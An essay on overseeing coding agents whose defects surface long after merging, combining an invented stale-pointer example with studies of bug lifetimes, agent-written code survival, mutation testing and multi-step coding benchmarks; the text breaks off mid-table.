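# Overseeing coding agents when failures appear long after and far from their causes

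## How a defect in code becomes a visible failure later

A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps to complete a task, such as fixing a reported bug or speeding up a slow program. Users judge its code mostly by running it and seeing whether the tests pass or the program crashes. This works well when a mistake shows up at once, but badly when the code passes every check, goes into service, and causes a failure weeks later in a part of the system that the agent never touched. Someone then has to notice the failure, find the faulty code, and work out which change introduced it. Programmers have had the same trouble with human-written code for decades, and most of what is known about it comes from them.

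### What feedback a coding agent gets

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop run by the software around the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the model a prompt with the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If the model requests a command, Codex runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can take hundreds of these rounds. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling another tool. From the agent's side, "its work is complete and control returns to the user."

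Inside the loop, the agent gets plenty of feedback. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of the software that surrounds such models, starts with the feedback that is easy to get from compilers, type checkers and linters (programs that flag suspicious code), which can report problems before the code runs. Running the code can produce exceptions, failed assertions and timeouts. Tests compare its behaviour with what somebody expected, and a human reviewer may comment too. The survey recommends that verification, rather than the model's confidence, should decide when to stop, so the loop can end once the required checks pass. This rule is sensible, but it means the agent misses whatever the checks miss, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a passing test covers only selected behaviour.

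Somebody then merges the agent's commit, a recorded change to the code, into the shared version, which sooner or later runs for customers. Feedback keeps coming after that as crash reports, alerts and support tickets, but it goes to the engineers on duty. The loop that Bolin describes has no step for returning this feedback to the agent that wrote the code, so the agent never sees it unless someone opens a new conversation and pastes in the crash report. Even when feedback does arrive in time, many agents use it only on the current task and approach the next one exactly as before. Zhou and colleagues call these agents "episodic".

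### A cached pointer

An invented case makes the problem concrete. A shop runs its order service in C++. Each order arrives in a buffer, which is a block of memory, and because setting up fresh memory takes time, the server reuses its buffers for later requests. Shortly after each order, a separate invoice job prints the customer's address. The original code copied the address out of the buffer and kept the copy. The shop asks a coding agent to make the service faster, and the agent removes the copying:

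```cpp
order.address = copy_text(request.address);  // before
order.address = request.address;             // after
```

The order now holds a pointer, which is the address's location in memory, instead of the text itself. If the invoice job reads that location before the server reuses the buffer, the invoice is correct. If the job runs later, it reads whatever is there now. Usually this is another customer's address, which is well formed, so the invoice prints without an error. Occasionally the newer request has a different layout, the bytes at that location aren't an address, and the invoice formatter crashes. The job also saves some of the wrong addresses to the customer database.

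The agent's one-line change made the service faster and passes the existing tests. Each test sends a single order and checks the invoice.

### From defect to corrupted state to failure

The standard engineering account, given in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), separates faults, errors and failures. A fault causes an error, which is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) describes the same sequence in programs as defect, infection and failure. In the plainest terms, a defect is the mistake in the code, corrupted state is the wrong value it leaves in memory or storage, and a failure is the visibly wrong behaviour. In the order service, the defect is the line that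 keeps a pointer, the corrupted state is the wrong address held in memory, and the failure is the crash.

Zeller describes four steps: a programmer creates the defect, some input makes the program execute it, the execution corrupts the state, and the corrupted state causes a failure. No step necessarily leads to the next. The program may never reach the faulty line, or may run it under conditions where it does no harm. A later operation may overwrite the wrong value before anything reads it, or the program may never need that value again. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it produces no error, and an error latent until something detects it.

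A wrong value in one component produces other wrong values as the computation continues, until one of them crosses the component's boundary and becomes bad input to the next component. This is why the invoice formatter crashes even though it contains no mistake.

The chain is more dependable when traced backwards, since every failure comes from a corrupted state and every corrupted state comes from a defect. The search is hard because there is so much to examine. Zeller shows a single moment in a run of the GNU C compiler, with 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them, any of which might be wrong. A run passes through millions to billions of such moments.

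Zeller's test for whether someone has found the cause of a failure is to change the suspected cause and see whether the failure goes away: "The proof of the error is in the fix." But a failure can also go away because of a symptom fix, a change that makes the failure disappear and leaves the defect in place. For example, if an engineer made the invoice formatter skip any address it cannot read, the crashes would stop, but wrong addresses would still be printed. Zeller guards against this by treating causes and errors separately and placing the defect at the point where a correct state becomes a corrupted one. To find that point, somebody has to be able to tell the two states apart. They can't do that from the formatter alone, because "14 Mill Lane" is a valid address and is wrong only for this order.

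### Why most wrong reads never show

Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, built on earlier work by Larry Morell to put probabilities on the chain. A program fails if and only if three conditions hold: execution reaches the defect, the defect corrupts the state, and the corruption reaches an output. The chance of a failure on any one input is then

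$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{executed}) \times P(\text{corrupts} \mid \text{executed}) \times P(\text{reaches output} \mid \text{corrupts})$$

and one small factor is enough to make the product tiny. Voas gives examples. Take a line that should compute the remainder of x after division by 10,000,000, in a program where x is nearly always positive and below 100. A programmer could put any number of wrong constants there and the result would almost always come out right. Or take a program that outputs x times y, where y is nearly always zero. The value of x can be complete nonsense and the output won't change.

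Voas and Miller describe how to estimate these probabilities in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*. They estimate how often a mistake at a given line would corrupt the program's state by altering the line and counting how often the resulting state differs. If the altered line runs 1,000 times and leaves a different state 345 times, the estimate is 0.345. They estimate how often corruption reaches the output by stopping the program just after the line, putting a random value into a variable, and checking whether the output changes when the program continues.

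Suppose every order in the order service executes the new line, in 2% of orders the server reuses the buffer before the invoice job reads it, and 0.5% of those wrong reads fail visibly. The visible failure rate is then 1 × 0.02 × 0.005, or 1 in 10,000 orders.

| Orders per day | Wrong reads per day | Visible failures per day | Mean wait for a visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (realistic test orders) | 1 | 0.005 | 200 days |
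| 500 (small shop) | 10 | 0.05 | 20 days |
| 1,000,000 (large shop) | 20,000 | 100 | about 14 minutes |

These waits vary a lot. With 50 test orders a day, there is a 37% chance of seeing no visible failure in 200 days. The table also keeps the 2% fixed, but buffers turn over more slowly when traffic is light, so the real waits on a quiet service would be longer than the table shows.

High traffic shortens the wait, and the large shop gets its first crash almost at once. It does nothing for the ratio. There are 200 wrong reads for every visible failure at any volume, so the large shop has 100 failures a day to look into and 19,900 wrong reads that raise no alarm. (By the definition that Avižienis and colleagues use, an invoice with the wrong address is already a failure, because the service is incorrect. For oversight, what matters is whether anyone notices.)

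The last factor therefore depends as much on who is checking as on the program. Suppose the shop's testers compare the address on every invoice with the customer's record. Every wrong read then counts as a visible failure, and with 50 test orders a day the mean wait drops from 200 days to one. This check won't work if every order uses the same dummy customer, because the wrong address and the right one will be identical.

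Repeating a test doesn't help if the test can't trigger the fault. A test that sends a single order never causes the server to reuse the buffer, so the middle factor is zero and the test passes even if it runs a million times. Avižienis and colleagues call the input that activates a dormant fault an activation pattern, which here is two orders close together. They add that nobody can reliably reproduce the activation of most faults left in large, complex software, because it depends on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

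*Unmasking a hidden singleton* describes a real bug of this kind at monday.com. Someone had copied and pasted the setup for a report service, which made all reports on a machine share one object, so simultaneous reports overwrote each other's document identifier. With about 200 reports a day spread over as many as 60 server instances, two reports almost never ran on the same instance at the same time. A load test that sent dozens of requests at once exposed the bug. The engineers recommend keeping a test in which at least two users hit the same instance concurrently. For the order service, one such test would be more useful than any number of tests that place a single order.

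### Delay and distance

"Later" can mean different things, which call for different tools. It can mean later in the same run of the program. OpenAI engineers investigating crashes in Rockset, a query engine, found that the stack pointer, the processor's record of where the current function keeps its working data, had gone wrong partway through a fairly simple function. Further calls still succeeded, and the program crashed only when the function tried to return. Even a delay of a tiny fraction of a second can hide the cause, because a snapshot taken at the crash shows the damage but not the moment it happened. In the order service, the snapshot would contain a formatter with garbage for an address and no trace of the server overwriting the buffer.

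Calendar delay is the number of days from the merge to the failure. GitHub's *How we found and fixed a rare race condition in our session handling* (2021) recounts that on 2 March 2021 a user was suddenly logged in as somebody else. Duo's *GitHub Fixes Bug That Could Have Routed Authenticated Sessions to Other Users* dates the bug to various times between 8 February and 5 March, so it had existed intermittently for up to three weeks before the user's report. In a busy codebase, other changes will have been merged in that time, and any of them might be the cause.

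Distance is how far apart the defect and the failure are in the code or across services. The wrong addresses in the shop's database increase both distance and calendar delay. Suppose a program that produces monthly statements reads one of them three weeks later and fails. The faulty line did not execute in that run. It may belong to another service, and the shop may have undone the agent's change in the meantime. An engineer could record everything the statement program did and still not find the defect, because the recording would include the wrong address but not the code that produced it.

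### Detecting, locating and attributing

A signal such as a test or a crash report can help in three separate ways, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is simply "good". It can detect a defect by showing that something is wrong, locate the defect by pointing to the faulty code, or attribute the defect to a particular change or decision.

GitHub's engineers had to answer all three for a bug in human-written Ruby code that closely resembles the one in the order service. They learned of it from users. A second person reported the same experience within hours, and the logs confirmed that sessions had jumped between people, but none of this showed where to look. The engineers first suspected a recent change to the load balancing, the layer that spreads traffic over machines, but the affected requests had taken a different path. The logs also showed that the mixed-up requests had run in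 the same process on the same machine, in one case directly after each other and in the other with two requests in between, so something was leaking from one request into a later one.

GitHub says the breakthrough was discovering that its web server, Unicorn, cleared and reused a single object for each request's data instead of creating a new one. GitHub had recently moved some checks into a background thread to improve performance. An error in that thread could cause the error-reporting code to access the shared object while it held another user's session. To reproduce this, the team needed a precise sequence of three requests, the first from someone who was not logged in.

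Only the background thread was new, and GitHub removed it on 5 March. The shared object and the unsafe error reporting had already been there, dormant in the sense of Avižienis and colleagues. By Zeller's test all three are causes, because removing any one of them would have prevented the failure. GitHub removed a second cause by patching Unicorn on 8 March. When a team traces a failure to a change, it tends to pick out whatever was new, so it learns what to revert but may not learn what to repair. Neither fix took back the sessions that had already gone to the wrong people, so GitHub logged everybody out. In the shop example, reverting the agent's commit would likewise leave the wrong addresses in the database.

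When an agent wrote the code, an investigator can trace a defect back further than the commit. The software around the model can keep a trajectory, the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, actions and tool outputs on a task. An investigator might learn from it whether the agent never opened the code that manages the buffers or opened it and misjudged it, which are mistakes that call for different remedies.

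### Judging the result or judging the work

Test results, crashes and customer complaints are outcome signals, which show what the code did when it ran. Process signals are about the change itself or the steps that produced it. For example, a reviewer might read the agent's one-line change and ask what other code writes to that memory. The reviewer can ask this on the day of the change, no matter how rare the failures will be.

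*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is an early and fairly clean comparison of the two kinds of feedback in language models, using school maths. The researchers trained one model on whether its final answers were right and another to imitate worked solutions step by step. The two models' final answers were about equally good, with 23.5% wrong for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the other. But among problems with a correct final answer, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions contained at least one wrong step, against 11.4% of the other model's. These last two figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The researchers counted wrong steps only in solutions with correct answers because wrong answers are easy to filter out, and the errors that survive the filter are the worrying ones, as with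 a code defect that passes its tests.

Evaluations of coding agents have mostly scored outcomes. *AgentLens* (2026), which scores the process instead, traces this habit to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues that made pass-or-fail scoring the standard. It is less clear how far the maths result carries over to code. A rater can usually check a step in a word problem by reading the solution up to that step. But the agent's line in the order service is harmless if the server gives every request its own memory, and a defect if the server reuses memory between requests. To find out which, a reviewer has to read the server's code, none of which is in the agent's change.

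## How long defects stay hidden, in human and agent-written code

The waiting times for the order service came from invented rates. Researchers have measured real waiting times, mostly in software that people wrote, and their results range from a few days to more than a year. Much of that variation arises because the studies start and stop counting at different events.

### Defects in human-written code

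In *SyzRetrospector*, Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024) studied 559 bugs that Syzbot had found in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Syzbot is Google's kernel fuzzer, a program that has fed the kernel randomised input around the clock since 2017 and watches for crashes. The researchers rebuilt old versions of the kernel and the fuzzer and searched back through them to find the earliest day Syzbot could have found each bug. On average, a bug was in the kernel for 331 days before Syzbot was able to find it, and another 74 days passed before Syzbot did.

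A bug's hidden time runs from when the faulty commit enters the main version of Linux to when Syzbot finds the bug. For bugs older than Syzbot, the count starts in July 2017, so it leaves out the first twelve years of a mistake from 2005 and makes the average too low. The researchers also dropped bugs they could not reproduce quickly, largely races, which depend on the exact timing of two operations. Leaving these out probably makes the 74-day figure too low as well. An attacker might have found some of these bugs much earlier than Syzbot did.

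Often these bugs were found when somebody extended the fuzzer to a part of the kernel that it could not reach before. In other cases, a change to the kernel exposed a mistake that was already there. One bug, present since February 2015, let a computer and a USB device treat the same message as going in opposite directions. The request then failed without a crash. On 22 May 2021 a developer added a warning for mismatched directions, and Syzbot found the bug two days later.

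A bug in a joystick driver shows how misleading the timing of a failure can be. The driver kept a pointer to memory that the kernel had already freed, a mistake similar to the one in the order service. The pointer usually landed somewhere valid, so nothing crashed. Then the developers of Btrfs, a filesystem, made it compress some small blocks of data that it had previously left uncompressed. The old pointer landed in one of these blocks, and after compression it pointed past the end, where a memory checker could catch it. An engineer who looked for what had changed just before the failure would have investigated the filesystem, even though the bug was in the driver.

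Google also runs OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source projects. Two studies of it report very different figures for how long bugs last, mostly because they measure different intervals. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, found a median of 5 days to detection across 23,907 bugs. Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, found a median lifespan of 324 days. OSS-Fuzz retests older versions to narrow down when a bug appeared, and Ding and Le Goues measure from the end of that range to the bug report. Keller and colleagues measure from the commit that probably introduced the bug, which they traced through the project's history, to the fix. Repair takes up little of the 324 days, since the median fix came 2 days after detection. But 47% of the bugs they could trace were older than the project's use of OSS-Fuzz, so the service could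 not have found them promptly. Keller and colleagues could trace only about 8,000 of 44,102 reports, so the two studies also cover somewhat different bugs.

The 5-day figure is more relevant for a team that already runs a fuzzer and is merging new code, provided the defect causes a crash that the fuzzer can trigger reliably. Flaky bugs, which the same input triggers only some of the time, take much longer to detect and fix. Ding and Le Goues report medians of 34 days to detect them and 43 days to fix them, compared with 4 and 5.1 days for other bugs. Developers had left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. Some of the flaky bugs may not be software faults, since a program can also time out because a machine is busy. But the data also leaves out the rarest flaky bugs, because OSS-Fuzz usually ignores a bug it can't reproduce and reports it only if it turns up very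 often.

The same split between quick and slow appears outside fuzzing. Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories*, measured fault lifetimes in 16 Java and Python projects. They counted from the oldest version in which a test still reproduces the fault until the fix, which again underestimates the lifetime. Developers fixed many faults on the day they appeared. The researchers sorted the remaining lifetimes into bins that double in width, and the fullest bins were 256 to 512 days for Java and 128 to 256 days for Python. They cite earlier work on Eclipse, Mozilla and other projects with the same general pattern.

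If every defect had the same chance of coming to light on any given day, lifetimes would follow an exponential curve. Callaghan and colleagues fitted one and found that it predicts too few long-lived faults. This is what one would expect if defects differ widely in how often they cause a visible failure, as the formula from Voas suggests they do. Suppose that half of all defects take 2 days on average to show and the other half take 400 days. The share still hidden after *t* days is then

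$$0.5\,e^{-t/2} + 0.5\,e^{-t/400}$$

After a month, almost none of the fast-failing half remains hidden, but 93% of the slow half does. After two years, 8% of all defects remain hidden. If every defect had the same average wait of 201 days, less than 3% would remain hidden by then. A first month without failures is therefore good evidence that a change contains no fast-failing defects, but very weak evidence that it contains no slow ones.

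Defects that take a long time to surface also accumulate. Most of the versions that Callaghan and colleagues examined contained several known faults, typically between 3 and 10, and only 15 of the 330 Java versions contained just one. When a program finally fails, any of several old mistakes may be the cause.

### What happens to agent-written lines after the merge

Agents have only recently begun writing much code, so nobody can yet observe defects in it that stay hidden for ten years, but there are signs of shorter delays. *Foresight-SWE*, a benchmark introduced in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), uses defects that the task description never mentioned and that developers later repaired in real projects. Developers took more than a month to fix 22% of these defects, and the median time to a fix for that group was 121 days. The tested agents could often fix the defects once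 they knew about them, but were much worse at foreseeing them while writing the change.

The most detailed comparison with human code is *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which covers code merged between May 2025 and May 2026 in 182 open-source repositories. For each added line, Xia and Miller measured the time from the merge to the first later commit that changed or deleted it. If nobody had edited a line by the end of the study, they knew only that it had lasted at least until then.

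The study's hazard ratio is the rate at which agent-written lines get edited divided by the rate for human-written lines in the same repository. For edits of any kind, the ratio was 1.11 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the data are compatible with no difference. The ratio varied a lot between projects and tended to be higher where teams merged more changes without review.

Xia and Miller then sorted the edits by purpose, using file types and commit messages, with a language model to settle unclear cases. Agent lines received corrective edits (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) at 1.49 times the rate of human lines. The interval runs from 1.05 to 2.12, so the true rate for agent lines could be barely higher or more than double. The absolute gap is modest. Within 180 days of the merge, a bug fix had touched 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Some of the "human" code probably had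 AI help that left no trace, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one.

Agent-written and human-written lines both collected fixes fastest in the first few weeks. The agent curve pulled ahead early and then ran roughly parallel to the human one. This seems to reflect an excess of mistakes that people find quickly, though it doesn't rule out that agents also write more defects that take longer to find. The researchers could not distinguish the agent effect before day 21 from the effect afterward. No line had more than 13 months of follow-up, and agent lines were younger on average, so a defect that stayed hidden as long as the average Linux bug would often not have surfaced before the study ended.

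Agents made close to half of the bug-fix edits to agent-written lines. Some failures are therefore brought back to an agent, though not necessarily in the session that wrote the code. Human developers also miss much of this feedback. In the OSS-Fuzz data of Keller and colleagues, the developer who introduced a bug fixed it only 46% of the time.

### Warnings that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 repositories. Each commit carried an explicit trace of an AI tool, such as an agent's name in the author field. The researchers ran linters and a security scanner on the code before and after each commit and kept only new warnings on changed lines, which gave 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, such as unused variables or overly broad error handling, which make code harder to maintain but may never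 cause a failure. Another 6.0% were correctness problems and 4.7% were security problems.

The period measured here starts at the AI commit but has no set endpoint. Liu and colleagues checked the latest version of each repository once and found the same warning still there in 22.7% of the cases they could track.

| Time since the AI commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
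| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The oldest group has about as many warnings left as the newest, though it should have the fewest if developers removed warnings at a steady rate. Perhaps developers remove most warnings soon after the commit and rarely return to the rest, which would match the pattern in human code, but this is a guess because the rows contain different commits from different projects. The 22.7% also isn't evidence that agents do worse than people, because there is no human comparison group. The researchers doubted that they could assemble one free of hidden AI help. They also count a warning as resolved if somebody deletes the whole file, so the true persistence may be a little higher.

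The time to a fix varies widely between cases. A maintainer of Stirling-PDF removed an unused variable the day after it was added. In librealsense, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and the maintainer added the definition three weeks later. In Firecrawl, a web-scraping tool, the agent Devin added a call that used a variable, `cache`, that did not exist in that function. The fix came 42 days later.

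The Firecrawl case is odd under the formula for failures because Python raises an error every time that line runs, so the defect easily corrupts the state and reaches the output. The fix must have been delayed because nobody ran the function, nobody reported the error, or nobody got round to fixing it. Catching the mistake earlier didn't require a better detection method, since an ordinary linter flags an undefined variable on the day of the commit. Undefined names make up 82% of the correctness problems in this dataset. The stale pointer in the order service would be much harder to catch with a linter.

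### The same code measured 88 ways

Studies of what happens to agent code after merging reach conflicting conclusions. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined how much of the conflict comes from how the code is measured. They analysed 854,139 lines, from 2,802 merged pull requests, in 88 ways, varying nine choices that included how to track a line that moves, which files to exclude, and how to decide why somebody edited a line.

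Choices such as which folders to include can outweigh the effect that a study is looking for. In an earlier analysis of the same code, about a third of the human lines were in folders of copied third-party or machine-generated code, compared with under 4% of the agent lines. Updating a copied library replaces all of its lines at once. Including these folders raised the share of human lines that somebody had modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, which made human code look short-lived.

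The result for Devin's code depended on the statistical method. When Rahman and colleagues treated each line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across repositories found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit can rewrite thousands of lines, so those changes are not independent. Once the researchers allowed for lines from the same repository changing together, only 3 of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. Code from agents under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and this result held under nearly every choice of analysis.

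They also reran the design of Xia and Miller on their own data. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant difference in overall modification, but the result for corrective modification depended on which classifier decided what counts as a fix. Keyword rules, which look for words in the commit message, had poor agreement with human labels, at 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Language models reached 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as agreement between two people. Keyword rules remain common. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), which compares how often agent and human changes introduce bugs, identifies fixes by words such as "crash" and "broken".

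A bad keyword can also distort the results for agent code in particular. In their earlier work, Rahman and colleagues found that a search for "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", the line that agents add to their commits. This raised the share of agent edits classed as preventive maintenance to 29.7%, compared with 18.8% for human edits.

The poor score for pure keyword rules doesn't carry over directly to the figure of 1.49, because Xia and Miller did not rely on keywords alone. When one of them labelled 100 commits by hand, the agreement with their classifier was 0.94. The two datasets also differ, since the one that Rahman and colleagues used includes pull requests only up to August 2025. Rahman and colleagues also describe a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, which checked whether each follow-up really was a fix and found that the odds of a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as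 high for agent pull requests. But when Rahman's group reran that study's design, the result also changed with a single choice. Agent code probably does need somewhat more early fixing, but the size of the excess is too uncertain to plan around.

### Why an edit or a warning is only a proxy

None of these comparisons of agent and human code records failures, and better classifiers would not change that. In the order service, the shop might patch the symptom in the invoice formatter, or it might fix the problem properly by giving each request its own memory. Neither fix edits the agent's line, so the line counts as code that survived. But when a bug fix rewrites a whole function, dozens of harmless lines count as corrected.

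The dates are also a problem, because an edit shows when somebody changed the code, which may be long after the first failure. At the large shop, the first crash comes within minutes, but if the engineers need six weeks to trace it, the line-tracking method records a lifetime of six weeks. It would record the same lifetime for a defect that stayed silent for six weeks and then took an hour to fix.

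Warnings are an even less direct measure of how long defects stay hidden. An unused variable can sit harmlessly in a program for ten years, and the order service can print wrong addresses without triggering a warning. Measuring the delay itself requires the date of the merge, the date of the first visible failure, and a confirmed link between the two.

### Silent failures in one agent system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, starts from failures instead of edits. Wu worked with Claude as a coding agent to build a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, many of them calling language models, and sends the results to its owner over chat apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026 they documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automated indicator stayed green. These silent periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. They are measured from the start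 of the failure, not from the merge of the faulty code, so they exclude any time the defect was dormant beforehand.

Wu groups the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A quirk of a macOS text tool killed a monitoring script, which stayed dead for 7 days |
| The code made a wrong assumption about its surroundings | 4 | A function looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
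| Some layer swallowed the error or stripped out its cause | 5 | An exhausted usage quota reached the owner as a bare "502: Bad Gateway" |
| A language model turned the error into plausible text | 4 | Error messages leaked into a model's input, and it reported a "Hugging Face platform crisis" |
| Somebody skipped an operational step, or a diagnostic tool was blind | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days |

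In the case of the swallowed errors, an automated tool inserted new code into eight scripts but left out a line the code needed, so all eight hit an undefined name. A safety guard caught the error each time and skipped the new check, and the scripts kept running. This was the same kind of mistake as Devin's in Firecrawl, but here it stayed hidden even when the faulty code ran.

The backup failure lasted longest because macOS was denying drive access to both the scheduled backup jobs and the commands used to diagnose them. The diagnostic commands returned empty output, which the investigation recorded as normal.

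Wu concludes from cases like these that how long a failure goes unnoticed depends on "observational distance", or how far the failure is from anything that watches for it, and not on how complicated the code is. The longest delays came from simple mistakes in places where no test runs, such as deployment settings and system permissions. The USB bug in Linux fits this well. It lasted six years with no check nearby and two days once there was one. But Wu never measures distance separately from the delay, and even describes the delay as a measure of distance, which makes the claim close to circular. The evidence is also only 22 incidents from one system, classified by the same pair who built it. The system was about three months old, so the study could not have found a failure that stayed hidden for a year.

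About 70% of the 22 failures came to light because a person read the output and thought it looked wrong. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, but they found almost none of the failures. Wu notes that this near-zero share is a result of selection, because an incident entered the collection only if it had reached production and stayed silent. Anything the tests caught was left out, so measuring what share of defects they catch would require counting those too. Wu also found that the system's automated audits, as they stood beforehand, could not have fully caught any of the 15 incidents checked. A similar caution applies to that finding, since any incident the audits had prevented would not be on the list.

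## What tests catch and what they let through

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with what somebody expected. A pass means the code met that one expectation on that one input, in a run that usually lasts a few seconds at most. The order service's test passes both before and after the agent's change because a single order on a quiet server gets the right invoice in both cases.

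A failing test detects a defect, and if the team tests every change before merging, it also comes close to identifying the cause, because only one change is new. Engineers can also compare which lines the failing and passing tests execute, and rank the lines by how likely they are to contain the defect. Most of this help is lost if the tests miss the defect before the merge. A test may expose it months later, but by then the team has merged many other changes.

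### How defects get past the tests

Tests often don't trigger the defect. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* describes a contributor to Pytest, a Python testing tool, who changed how it recognises virtual environments, the folders that hold a project's installed packages. The new code looked for a marker file that Python normally creates. Environments made with conda, a package manager, don't have this file, so Pytest began collecting test files from the packages installed in them. The change had passed its tests and a review, and the problem surfaced 23 days later.

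A test run can also be too short to reveal a failure. If a server fails to release a little memory after each request, a test that makes ten requests will pass, but the server may run out of memory a week later.

Sometimes a test runs the faulty code but doesn't check what it did. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision of a coding benchmark, discards 33 tasks because their tests left part of the requested change unchecked. One task required a cache, but the tests covered only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

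Finally, the requirement that exposes the defect may not exist yet. Suppose the shop had originally printed each invoice before accepting the next order. The agent's pointer would always have been valid, and no test of the service could have failed. If the shop moved invoicing to a background job a year later, the same line would start to produce wrong addresses. People could reasonably disagree about whether the line was defective before that change.

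The Foresight-SWE benchmark measures how often agents write defects that today's tests miss. Each of its 212 tasks comes from a pair of real changes, the second of which repaired a defect in the first, a median of 88 days later. The agent sees only the original task, but its code must pass that task's tests and, separately, the tests developers wrote for the repair. Across 11 models, agents passed the original tests in 60.7% of cases and both sets in 14.8%, so about three quarters of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the later ones. When the researchers told agents about the defect, the success rate was 91.2%. In 129 of the 212 cases, the later test fails because of a wrong result rather than an exception, so users might have seen no error.

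The developers who wrote the original changes missed all 212 defects, which is how the defects got into the benchmark, so this doesn't show that agents have less foresight than people. The relevant figure for delay here is the 88 days, because the paper's 121 days for slow repairs comes from the issue tracker of Django, a web framework, and is counted from the bug report.

### Planting defects to test the tests

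Mutation testing estimates how much a test suite lets through. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and runs the tests on the altered program, called a mutant. The mutant is "killed" if any test fails and "live" if they all pass. A live mutant probably means that some behaviour is unchecked. The agent's edit to the order service looks like a mutant in which a tool has replaced a function call with its argument. If the shop had tried that mutation beforehand, every test would have passed, showing that no test depended on the copying.

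In *Latent Mutants*, Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis (2025) studied what happens to live mutants, those that tests execute without failing, as a project grows. They planted 131,308 mutants in old versions of 13 open-source Java projects. The tests killed 67.3% of them, and 11.2% stayed live. The remaining 21.5% had other outcomes, such as a timeout or no test executing the altered line. Subtle changes stayed live more often, with 37.4% of the mutants that shifted a boundary, as from `<` to `<=`, staying live, compared with 5.7% of those that reversed a condition.

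The researchers then carried the live mutants forward through each project's real history. Whenever developers changed the file that contained a mutant, the researchers reran the tests the project had at that point. They could reproduce 12,239 live mutants in this way, and 10,383 of them had a clear outcome:

| Outcome | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A test exposed it within 365 days | 364 | 3.5% |
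| A developer overwrote or deleted the code first | 4,963 | 47.8% |
| Still hidden after 365 days | 5,056 | 48.7% |

The 364 exposed mutants went undetected for an average of 104 days, with a median of 51. Those figures are low partly because the study limited them to a year. Without the limit, the average is 425 days and the median 243, and the share ever exposed rises to about 5%. Even then, developers incidentally removed about eight live mutants for every one that a test exposed. Waiting for the test suite to grow is therefore a poor way to find the defects it misses.

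In 91.7% of the exposed cases, nobody had changed the mutated line. Sohn and colleagues attribute the exposure to changes in other code in the same file, but the test suite was also growing, so new tests may have exposed some of these cases. Either way, an engineer who looked only at the most recent change would often have examined the wrong code, as with the joystick driver and the Btrfs filesystem.

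The 3.5% doesn't measure the share of real hidden defects that eventually surface. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could ever kill them. The study also counts only test failures, whereas users expose real defects too. All of the code dates from 2019 or earlier, so the study provides no direct evidence about agent-written code or the tests that agents write.

*Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole repositories, already uses mutation to check the tests that grade them. It starts from a solution that passes, breaks it on purpose, and requires the hidden tests to reject each broken version. The accompanying reviews found a test suite that accepted code that violated a stated ban on input and output. A person still has to inspect each task, which takes about one to two hours.

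### Agents that build on their own code

Several benchmarks now have agents extend their own code over many steps, and success usually falls as the work goes on. Delayed defects can cause this decline, but so can other problems. A delayed defect passes every check that exists at the time and fails a later one. A regression makes a previously passing test fail, so a team that reruns its old tests finds it at the next step. Code can also become longer and more tangled while still doing what it should.

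*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reveals each programming problem in stages. In one problem, the agent writes a search tool for Python files and must later add other languages and searches by code structure. The steps are much larger in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), where one task is to write an interpreter for Lua 5.1 and then extend it to support version 5.5. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an old version of a real Python project and has them work towards a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead.

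| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier behaviour retested? | Models | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues | 36 problems with 196 checkpoints | Yes, with all earlier tests | 15 | GPT 5.5 does best and passes everything at 14.8% of checkpoints; no model solves a whole problem |
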